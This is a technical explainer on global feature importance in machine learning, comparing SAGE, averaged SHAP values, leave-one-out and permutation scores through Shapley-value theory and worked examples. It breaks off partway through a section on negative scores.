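# Global feature importance: SAGE and additive measures compared with averaged local attributions

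## What do feature importance, Shapley values and SHAP mean?

A feature importance score measures how much a predictive model relies on one of its inputs. Researchers have proposed many such scores, which often rank the same inputs differently, partly because "relies on" has more than one meaning.

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area and its distance from the city centre. Its average prediction is 600 euros, but it predicts 750 for one particular flat. Someone looking at that flat may want a local explanation, which shows why the prediction is 750 rather than 600. The firm that runs the model is more likely to want a global explanation, which shows which inputs matter overall, perhaps because collecting them costs money. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same distinction between local methods, which explain individual predictions,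 such as one patient's diagnosis, and global methods, which explain a model's behaviour across the entire dataset.

Local attributions and global importance measures usually give each input one number. A local attribution divides a single prediction among the inputs, while a global importance score describes an input's importance over the whole data distribution. The most common way to get global scores is to compute local attributions with SHAP for many cases and average their absolute values. Another method, SAGE, directly divides the model's predictive performance among the inputs. SHAP and SAGE are both based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, so they share most of their vocabulary.

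### Features, loss and risk

A model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$ and returns a prediction $f(X)$ of an outcome $Y$. A feature is one input variable, such as the floor area of a flat. Capital letters stand for random quantities and small letters for particular values, so $X$ holds the features of a flat drawn at random and $x$ holds those of a particular flat.

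The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is the penalty for one prediction given the true outcome $y$. For a quantity like rent the usual choice is the squared error: if the model predicts 750 and the flat lets for 700, the loss is $50^2 = 2{,}500$. For a model that outputs class probabilities it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The risk is the average loss over the data distribution,

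$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

and analysts estimate it by averaging the loss over a sample of cases with known outcomes.

A prediction can be computed from $x$ alone, but a loss also requires $y$. So measuring how far distance moves the predicted rent is different from measuring how much distance reduces the error, and a feature can change the predictions a lot without improving them.

### Taking a feature away

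One can explain a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, by using the coefficient $\beta_i$ as the global score of feature $i$ and the product $\beta_i x_i$ as its local attribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that the product implicitly compares $x_i$ with 0, which can be an arbitrary baseline. Their example is a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs, applied to a man. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1 and the model is adjusted to make exactly the same predictions.

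An attribution therefore needs a stated comparison, and the natural one is with the same model without the feature. However, most models cannot run with a missing input. One solution is to train a new model without the feature, but the result then describes a family of models rather than the one in use. Another is to fill in a fixed default value, which makes the attribution depend on an arbitrary zero again. SHAP and SAGE keep the original model and average its output over plausible values of the missing features.

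Call the set of features that the model may use a coalition, $S$, and the remaining features $\bar S$. The restricted model $f_S$ is the original model with the features in $\bar S$ averaged out. There are two common ways to average. Marginal removal draws the missing features from the data regardless of the values of the features that stay:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the values of the features that stay:

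$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Suppose the rent model is $f = 200 + 10 \times \text{area} - 50 \times \text{distance}$, with area in square metres and distance in kilometres, and the average flat has 60 square metres and lies 4 kilometres out. For a flat of 80 square metres, marginal removal of distance gives $200 + 800 - 200 = 800$ euros, because averaging a linear model over distances is the same as using the average distance. But if large flats tend to lie further out, and those of 80 square metres are 6 kilometres out on average, conditional removal gives $200 + 800 - 300 = 700$ euros.

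The two versions coincide when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. Conditional removal is also much harder to carry out. Chen and colleagues note that hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so conditioning on that height leaves almost nobody to average over. Researchers have long disagreed about which version to use when features are correlated.

Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into a framework that defines an explanation by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure as features are removed, and how to summarise the results as one number per feature. In their classification, SHAP and SAGE always use the same summary and can use the same removal method, since both are defined with conditional removal. They differ in the behaviour measured, which is a single prediction for SHAP and the loss over the dataset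 for SAGE.

### The Shapley value

A feature's contribution depends on which other features are already present, so the summary has to account for all $2^d$ coalitions (subsets) of the $d$ features. Removing only one feature at a time can make useful features look useless, because when two features carry the same information, removing either one changes little.

Game theorists studied another form of this problem, in which players must divide what they achieve together. A value function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition of players. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose there are two employees, Ana and Ben. The profit is 0 with nobody there, 40 with Ana alone, 10 with Ben alone, and 80 with both. If Ana arrives first, she adds 40 and Ben then adds another 40. If Ben arrives first, he adds 10 and Ana then adds 70. Their Shapley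 values are their average contributions over the two orders, 55 for Ana and 25 for Ben.

In general, the Shapley value of player $i$ is the average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can join. With $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ for the full set,

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. Of the $d!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after. With three players, joining the empty coalition has weight 1/3, joining each of the two possible single players has weight 1/6, and joining the pair has weight 1/3.

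Four properties characterise this rule.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Ana and Ben's shares sum to 80.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: if adding $i$ never changes the value of any coalition, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(a v + b w) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$ for any two value functions $v$ and $w$. If the company had two branches, an employee's share of the combined profit would be the sum of the shares in each.

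No other rule has all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof, which splits a game into pieces that each add a fixed amount when everyone in a certain group is present. Ana and Ben's game has three such pieces: 40 when Ana is there, 10 when Ben is there, and 30 when both are. Efficiency and the dummy property give the 40 to Ana and the 10 to Ben. Symmetry splits the 30 into 15 each, and linearity adds up the pieces, giving Ana $40 + 15 = 55$ and Ben $10 + 15 = 25$. Every game with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ can be split like this (with some pieces possibly negative), so the four properties determine every player's share.

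That result determines how to divide a total, but not which total to divide. Treating a model as a game requires choosing a value function, and each choice has its own unique division. Sarpong and Commey consider the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. If a missing feature takes the value 0, each feature gets 1/2, because the product is 0 unless both are present. If the missing features take the values $(1, 0)$ instead, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its replacement value.

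*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the dummy property in terms of the model: a feature that never changes the prediction has a Shapley value of zero. This holds under marginal removal, but under conditional removal a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses, because it is not a dummy in that game.

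### SHAP values

The SHAP value of a feature is its Shapley value in the game where the payoff is the restricted model's prediction at one point, $v_x(S) = f_S(x_S)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the name, short for Shapley additive explanations. The empty coalition yields the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ and the full coalition yields $f(x)$, so by efficiency

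$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x).$$

The SHAP values for a prediction sum to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee defined them with conditional removal, then proposed marginal removal as an approximation that treats the features as independent. The approximation became the default in the SHAP software, so "SHAP value" in an applied paper often means the marginal version.

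For a linear model with independent features the sum over coalitions collapses. The restricted model keeps the actual values of the features in $S$ and replaces the others by their means:

$$f_S(x_S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ turns $\beta_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$ into $\beta_i x_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average over coalitions is that same number:

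$$\phi_i(x) = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

With marginal removal, the derivation also holds for correlated features, because the averaging ignores the correlation. Lundberg and Lee give the intercept as the starting value, but the starting value and the attributions add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction, $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]$.

Suppose the flat estimated at 750 euros has 80 square metres and lies 5 kilometres out. Area gets $10 \times (80 - 60) = 200$ and distance gets $-50 \times (5 - 4) = -50$. Together they make 150, the gap between 750 and the average of 600. The flat's size therefore adds 200 euros to the estimate, and its location takes off 50.

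These values do not yet answer the firm's question. A flat of average size has a SHAP value of zero for area, even if the model depends heavily on area for other flats. Across the whole city, the positive and negative values average to zero, so people who want a global score average the absolute values instead. The calculation also does not use the actual rent, so area gets 200 and distance gets −50 whether the flat lets for 740 euros or 400.

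### A short history

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it became a central solution concept of cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Statisticians arrived at the Shapley value formula more than once, unaware of earlier work, when they looked for a way to divide the $R^2$ of a regression (the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains) among correlated predictors. Pintér, in *Regression games*, credits Chevan and Sutherland with the first such use, in 1991, and adds that they did not recognise the rule as the Shapley value until Stufken pointed it out a year later. The idea is probably older. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent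 inputs*, trace it to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues, whose measure averages the gain in $R^2$ from a predictor over all orders in which the predictors can enter the regression. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, came to it from game theory. They wanted a remedy for multicollinearity, which can make a presumably useful predictor appear to contribute a negative amount to the fit. According to Pintér, they did not know the earlier papers.

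In 2014 Art Owen extended the idea from regressions to functions in general. He defined the payoff of a set of inputs as the variance of the function's output that the set explains, and he assumed that the inputs were independent. For a linear function, input $j$ receives $\beta_j^2 \sigma_j^2$, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient and $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance. In 2016 Song and colleagues extended the approach to dependent inputs under the name Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur argued that, unlike an earlier variance decomposition, this approach cannot give an input negative importance.

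Machine learning researchers first used Shapley values to explain individual predictions. Around 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided each prediction among its features by the Shapley rule, using random sampling to avoid enumerating every coalition. A related method, Quantitative Input Influence, followed in 2016. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee provided a common framework by showing that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. They also showed that, within this class, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the constant and the feature terms add up to the prediction, a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition.

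Soon afterwards, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) returned to the global question in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, which introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). In SAGE, the payoff for a coalition of features is the reduction in risk it achieves over a constant prediction. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, lists two closely related methods, one by Casalicchio and colleagues from 2019 and one by Williamson and Feng from 2020, and calls SAGE more widely adopted.

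## What is an additive importance measure?

SAGE and several older scores rate features by how much they reduce a model's risk. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much the risk rises when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. Covert and colleagues, who introduced SAGE, defined a class called additive importance measures that includes SAGE and these older scores. The definition starts from how well a coalition of features predicts the outcome.

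### Predictive power

The predictive power of a coalition is the reduction in risk that it achieves over a constant prediction. Its size depends on which model uses the coalition. One option is the best possible model:

$$v(S) = \min_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y, Y)] - \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X_S), Y)].$$

The first term is the risk of the best constant $\hat y$, and the second is the risk of the best function $g$ of the features in $S$. Covert and colleagues call this universal predictive power. It describes the data and involves no particular model. The other option is to keep one model $f$ and average out the features outside $S$, which gives model-based predictive power:

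$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)].$$

Here $f_S$ is the restricted model and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. Estimating $v$ directly requires training a new model for every coalition, whereas $v_f$ can be estimated using only $f$.

A bad model can have far less predictive power than its features allow. Suppose $Y = X_1$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The best constant prediction has a risk of 1 and the best model has a risk of 0, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. A model that predicts $2X_1$ is always off by $X_1$, so its risk is 1 and $v_f(\{1\}) = 0$. A model that predicts $3X_1$ has a risk of 4, so its predictive power is −3.

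If $f$ is the best possible model, $v_f$ and $v$ coincide for the usual losses, provided that removal is conditional. With squared error the best model is $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, and conditional removal turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S],$$

which is the best model on $S$ alone. The same argument works for cross-entropy when $f^*$ outputs the true class probabilities. Predictive power then has a familiar meaning. With squared error it is $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$, the variance of the outcome that the features explain. With cross-entropy it is the mutual information between $Y$ and $X_S$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $X_S$.

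Marginal removal breaks the equality when features are correlated. Let $Y = X_1$ as before, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model be $f = X_1$. The copy predicts $Y$ perfectly, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$. But marginal removal replaces $X_1$ with its average, whatever $X_2$ is, so $v_f(\{2\}) = 0$.

Real models are not optimal, so $v_f$ approximates $v$ with some error. A restricted model's excess risk is how far its risk exceeds that of the best model on the same features. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that, apart from sampling noise, the error in an estimated SAGE value is a weighted average of the changes in excess risk when the feature joins a coalition. A model with the same excess risk on every coalition would therefore still give the right scores.

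### The definition

Importance would be easy to report if each feature always added the same amount of predictive power, whichever features were already present:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \quad \text{for all } S, T \text{ without } i.$$

The importance of feature $i$ would then simply be $v(\{i\})$. Since this rarely holds, Covert and colleagues ask only for an approximation. A method is an additive importance measure if it assigns scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ for which some constant $\phi_0$ makes

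$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

a proxy for predictive power, $u(S) \approx v(S)$. Methods that approximate $v_f$ count too, because $v_f$ itself approximates $v$. The definition puts no limit on the error, so a method can qualify and still be far off for most coalitions.

With ten features, $v$ has 1,024 values and the proxy has 11 adjustable numbers, so the proxy can fit $v$ exactly only in special cases. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) show that, for squared error, the predictive powers of two groups of features add up if the groups are independent and the best predictor is a sum of one function of each group. Dependencies between the groups violate the first condition, and interactions between them violate the second.

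In one of their examples, the features don't interact. A student's exam points are $Y = 4X_1 + 4X_2$, where $X_1$ is 1 if the student did the homework and $X_2$ is 1 if the student studied for at least ten hours. Each feature is 1 for half of the students, and the two features are equal for 75% of students. Either feature alone explains a variance of 9, but together they explain only 12, because each partly predicts the other.

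Dependence can also make a feature contribute more once another is known. Let $Y = 4X_1 + 2X_2$, where $X_2$ now records attendance at a review session that students who did their homework tend to skip, so the two features agree for only 25% of students. Attendance is worth two points, but students who attend are less likely to have done the homework, so attendees and non-attendees both average 3 points and attendance alone explains nothing. Homework alone explains 2.25 and the two together explain 3, so attendance adds 0 to the empty coalition and 0.75 to homework.

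Features can also interact and overlap when $v$ is additive. König and colleagues take $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ with normal features whose correlation is 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and both together explain all of it, as for $Y = X_1 + X_2 $ with independent features. The gain from the interaction and the loss from the overlap cancel, so any score computed from $v$ as a share of the variance is the same in both cases.

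### Three families of scores

Covert and colleagues sort existing methods by the coalitions for which the proxy is accurate.

**All features but one.** LOCO, also called feature ablation, retrains the model without feature $i$ and records the rise in risk:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{-i}(X_{-i}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other features and $f_{-i}$ for the model trained on them. If both models are the best possible, this equals $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$. Setting $\phi_0 = v(D) - \sum_i \phi_i$ then makes the proxy exact for the full set and for every set that lacks one feature.

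Permutation importance avoids the retraining. It keeps $f$ and replaces $X_i$ with a value $\tilde X_i$ from a random other row:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(\tilde X_i, X_{-i}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

A conditional version of permutation draws $\tilde X_i$ from its distribution given the other features, and mean imputation sets it to $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$. Like ordinary permutation, both approximate $v_f(D) - v_f(D \setminus \{i\})$. Ordinary permutation assumes that the features are independent, and mean imputation assumes both independence and a linear model.

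Both permutation scores average the loss over random replacements, whereas a restricted model averages the predictions before computing the loss, so the scores differ in size. Suppose the rent model from the previous section, with its coefficient of −50 euros per kilometre, is the best possible model, and distance has a variance of 4 and is independent of area. A restricted model without distance has an extra risk of $50^2 \times 4 = 10{,}000$. Shuffling replaces one flat's distance with another's, and the difference between two independent distances has a variance of 8, so the risk rises by 20,000. For the best possible model under squared error, conditional permutation doubles every score in this way, so the ranking stays the same.

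**One feature alone.** Here the analyst trains a model $g_i$ on a single feature and compares it with the best constant, whose risk is $r_0$:

$$\phi_i = r_0 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(g_i(X_i), Y)], \qquad \phi_0 = 0.$$

The proxy is accurate for the empty coalition and for single features. The squared correlation between $X_i$ and $Y$ is another measure of this kind, and it equals the share of variance in $Y$ that a linear function of $X_i$ explains. It does not capture nonlinear relationships. For example, if $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_1$ is symmetric around 0, the squared correlation is 0 even though $X_1$ determines $Y$.

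Shapley Net Effects, which Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed in 2001, computes the Shapley values of $v$, using a separate linear regression for each coalition to estimate $v$. SAGE computes the Shapley values of $v_f$. Both methods fit the proxy to all coalitions at once by weighted least squares.

One-alone, leave-one-out and Shapley scores all measure what a feature adds to coalitions of other features. A one-alone score uses the empty coalition, and a leave-one-out score uses the coalition of all the other features. The Shapley value includes both, each with weight $1/d$, and spreads the remaining weight over the coalitions in between. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) accordingly describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) values over submodels.

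An example from *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows how much the results can differ. In a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, $X_1$ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. Alone, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of $Y$'s variance. A coalition explains as much as its member closest to $Y$, so all three together explain 3.

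| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 3 |

Only the Shapley scores add up to the 3 available.

### Two games in bits

The differences are clearest in two games with binary features. In the first, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin flips and $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In the second, $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The loss is cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms, so predictive power is measured in bits, and both games have one bit to explain.

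In the XOR game, knowing only one feature leaves $Y$ a fair coin flip, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$, while $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. In the copy game, all three values are 1.

| Score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | XOR | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave one out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With two features, the Shapley value of each is the average of its one-alone and leave-one-out scores. These scores are 0 and 1 in the XOR game and 1 and 0 in the copy game, so the Shapley value is 1/2 in both. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) adds features in random orders and plots the gains, which shows a difference that averaging over the orders hides. In a redundant pair, only the feature added first improves the model, while in a synergistic pair, only the one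 added second does.

Each proxy is wrong for different coalitions. The one-alone proxy gives the pair 0 bits in the XOR game and 2 bits in the copy game, but the true value is 1 bit in both. The leave-one-out proxy is right for every coalition that has a member, but it gives the empty coalition −1 bit in the XOR game and 1 bit in the copy game instead of 0. The Shapley proxy is right for the empty coalition and the pair, but it gives a single feature half a bit, which is too high in the XOR game and too low in the copy game.

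### What each family misses

One-alone scores miss features that work only in combination, and leave-one-out (LOCO) scores miss features that have substitutes. Both errors occur in ordinary data. König and colleagues computed LOCO scores for a model that predicts the quality of about 6,500 wines from chemical measurements. Citric acidity looked irrelevant, although it was one of the best predictors on its own, because volatile acidity provides most of the same information. Residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores but little predictive power alone. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which cancel unless the model has both. In data on Californian house prices, longitude and latitude had high LOCO scores mainly because together they identify a location, while income scored low despite being a useful predictor by itself.

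A feature can receive Shapley credit in all of these situations, and the score alone does not show which one applies. A feature that scores 0.5 bits may be indispensable, or it may be one that the analyst could delete without losing predictive power. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the copy game, with two identical models as the players, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy.

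Redundant features also split the credit, so each scores lower. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) take three fair binary features and let $Y$ be 1 if $X_1$ is 1 and at least one of $X_2$ and $X_3$ is 1. The Shapley scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15 bits. Adding three copies of $X_1$ to the data lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the scores of the other two original features to 0.18 each. The four versions of $X_1$ still total about 0.6 bits, but $X_1$ now ranks below $X_2$ and $X_3$. Catav and colleagues worry that a scientist who suspects one biological mechanism, and therefore measures many proteins related to it, would make every one of those proteins look unimportant.

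They propose to score a feature by its largest contribution to any coalition, because adding copies of the feature cannot lower that score. Zheng and Raskutti, who want redundant features to score zero, propose the smallest contribution. Neither rule distinguishes the two games, because the largest contribution is 1 and the smallest is 0 for every feature in both. Zheng and Raskutti's rule also requires that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one, which is not true of XOR.

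Distinguishing the games requires more than one number per feature. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits a feature's largest contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, adapt the idea to a fixed model. The unique part is the feature's smallest contribution, the redundant part is its contribution alone minus the smallest, and the synergistic part is its largest contribution minus its contribution alone. Each XOR feature therefore gets 0, 0 and 1, and each copy gets 0, 1 and 0. The drawback is that finding the smallest and largest contributions requires searching all coalitions, and Aghilar and colleagues note that searching only some of them can overstate the unique part.

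Verdinelli and Wasserman object to additivity because they see no reason why importance should add up, especially when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, whereas a LOCO score is simply the rise in risk from dropping the feature. Their objection is fair when the question is about removing a feature, since each copy gets half a bit even though dropping either one does not increase risk. But Covert and colleagues treat additivity as an approximation to $v$ rather than a property of it, and a SAGE value can be interpreted as a share of the total reduction in risk.

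### Scores outside the class

Mean absolute SHAP is not an additive importance measure, because SHAP values do not depend on the outcome. Shuffling the rents among the flats while keeping the same model would leave the scores unchanged, but the features would then carry no information about rent, so $v(S)$ would be 0 for every coalition. A sum of these scores therefore cannot be a proxy for predictive power. *xplainfi* also distinguishes scores on the scale of the prediction from scores on the scale of the loss. Applying SHAP to the loss on each labelled example and averaging the results without taking absolute values does give an additive importance measure.

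Covert and colleagues also leave out scores that depend on the internals of one type of model, such as the size of linear coefficients or the number of times a decision tree splits on a feature. These scores can behave oddly even in simple cases such as XOR data. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that the built-in gain score of XGBoost, a library for tree models, was 1 for one XOR feature and 0 for the other. A tree has to split on one feature first, which gains nothing, so the feature it splits on next receives all the gain.

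### Was the framework new?

The SAGE paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. One of the four reviewers called lack of novelty the paper's main limitation. The reviewer objected mostly to the method, because SHAP already used Shapley values and the sampling algorithm seemed to be the only real contribution. The reviewer also thought the paper spent too much space on conceptual review. Covert, Lundberg and Lee replied that the framework was itself a contribution, because it showed that existing methods summarise interactions with different trade-offs, which users had been accepting unknowingly. They added that estimating the global score directly was orders of magnitude faster.

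The reviewer had reason to say that the paper's components were not new, since Lipovetsky and Conklin had used the Shapley rule to divide predictive power in 2001. The classification by coalitions is harder to find in earlier work, and two of the other reviewers praised the paper's comparison of existing methods.

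## What does SAGE estimate?

The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value in the game whose payoff is $v_f$, the model-based predictive power. Covert and colleagues define it as a weighted sum over the coalitions without $i$:

$$\phi_i(v_f) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \omega_S\,\bigl[v_f(S \cup \{i\}) - v_f(S)\bigr], \qquad \omega_S = \frac{1}{d\,\binom{d-1}{|S|}}.$$

The term in brackets is the fall in risk when the model gains access to feature $i$ on top of the features in $S$. The risk of the average prediction appears in both values of $v_f$ and cancels, which leaves

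$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{S \cup \{i\}}(X_{S \cup \{i\}}), Y)].$$

The weight $\omega_S$ equals the fraction with factorials in the general Shapley formula, but this form describes a two-step random draw. The first step draws a coalition size from 0 to $d-1$, each with probability $1/d$. The second step draws one of the $\binom{d-1}{|S|}$ coalitions of that size, all equally likely. The SAGE value of feature $i$ is therefore the expected fall in risk when $i$ joins a coalition drawn this way.

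### Units and total

SAGE values have the same units as the loss. These are bits or nats for cross-entropy, depending on the base of the logarithm, and squared units of the outcome for squared error, such as squared euros when predicting rent.

By the efficiency property, they sum to the model's whole gain over its average prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(v_f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

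Suppose rents have a standard deviation of 200 euros, the rent model's average prediction equals the average rent, and the model's root mean squared error is 100 euros. Then the features' SAGE scores sum to $200^2 - 100^2 = 30{,}000$ squared euros. Dividing each score by the variance of the rents, 40,000, gives that feature's contribution to the model's $R^2$, which is 0.75.

The SAGE scores sum to the difference between the model's performance and its performance with all features averaged out, as the documentation for the R package *xplainfi* states. The paper on the package describes them as summing to the overall model loss, which cannot be right as written, because a perfect model has a loss of 0 but the largest possible gain to divide among its features.

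### A worked example

A set of lecture slides, Interpretable Machine Learning's *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)*, compares SAGE with permutation importance on a model with an interaction. Take four independent features, each uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$Y = X_1 X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the features. The model is $f(x) = x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the best possible one, and the loss is squared error. $X_4$ is irrelevant. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same results.

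Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so the product $X_1 X_2$ has variance $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$. If either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is missing, the restricted model averages the product to 0. Including both $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore adds 1/9 to a coalition's value, and including $X_3$ adds 1/3. The full set has value $1/9 + 1/3 = 4/9$.

$X_3$ adds 1/3 to every coalition, so its SAGE value is 1/3. $X_4$ adds nothing to any coalition, so its value is 0. $X_1$ adds 1/9 to the coalitions that contain $X_2$ and nothing to the others. Those coalitions are $\{2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{2,4\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, with weights 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The weights add up to 1/2, the probability that $X_2$ comes before $X_1$ in a random order, so the SAGE value of $X_1$ is $1/2 \times 1/9 = 1/18$. By the same calculation, the SAGE value of $X_2$ is also 1/18.

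Permutation importance replaces $X_1$ with a value $\tilde X_1$ from another row. This changes the prediction by $(\tilde X_1 - X_1) X_2$, and the risk rises by the average square of that change, $2/3 \times 1/3 = 2/9$. Replacing $X_3$ in the same way raises the risk by 2/3.

| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Leave one out | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/9 |
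| Permutation | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 0 | 10/9 |
| SAGE | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 |

Permutation importance differs from SAGE here for two reasons. One is the same doubling that occurs for distance in the rent model. Each value in the table's permutation row is twice the value in the row above it.

The other reason is the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Losing either feature destroys the whole product, so a leave-one-out score assigns the full 1/9 to each. The leave-one-out scores therefore sum to 5/9, which is more than the model has gained. SAGE divides the 1/9 between the two features. As a result, $X_3$ scores three times as much as $X_1$ under permutation but six times as much under SAGE.

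Both ratios are correct. If an analyst loses access to $X_1$ alone, the risk rises by 1/9, which is twice the SAGE value of $X_1$. Losing $X_2$ as well doesn't raise the risk further. xplainfi's documentation warns that SAGE values are harder to interpret than permutation scores.

The slides go further and conclude that permutation importance rates $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ as equally relevant. The tie occurs only when the features take just the values −1 and 1, as on a later slide, and not when they are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, as the slides first describe them. In the two-valued case, $X_1X_2$ has the same variance as $X_3$, so with squared error all three permutation scores are 2, while the SAGE values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

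### Negative scores

A negative SAGE value means that adding the feature makes the model's predictions worse, on average over coalitions. The sign does not indicate whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. Distance lowers the predicted rent, but it has a positive SAGE value if it makes the predictions more accurate.

A linear model with independent features shows when scores turn negative. Let the true coefficient of feature $i$ be $\beta_i$, the model's coefficient $b_i$, and the feature's variance $\sigma_i^2$. Without the feature, the model misses its whole effect, which contributes $\beta_i^2 \sigma_i^2$ to the risk. With the feature, only the mistake in the coefficient remains, which contributes $(\beta_i - b_i)^2 \sigma_i^2$. The difference is the same for every coalition, so

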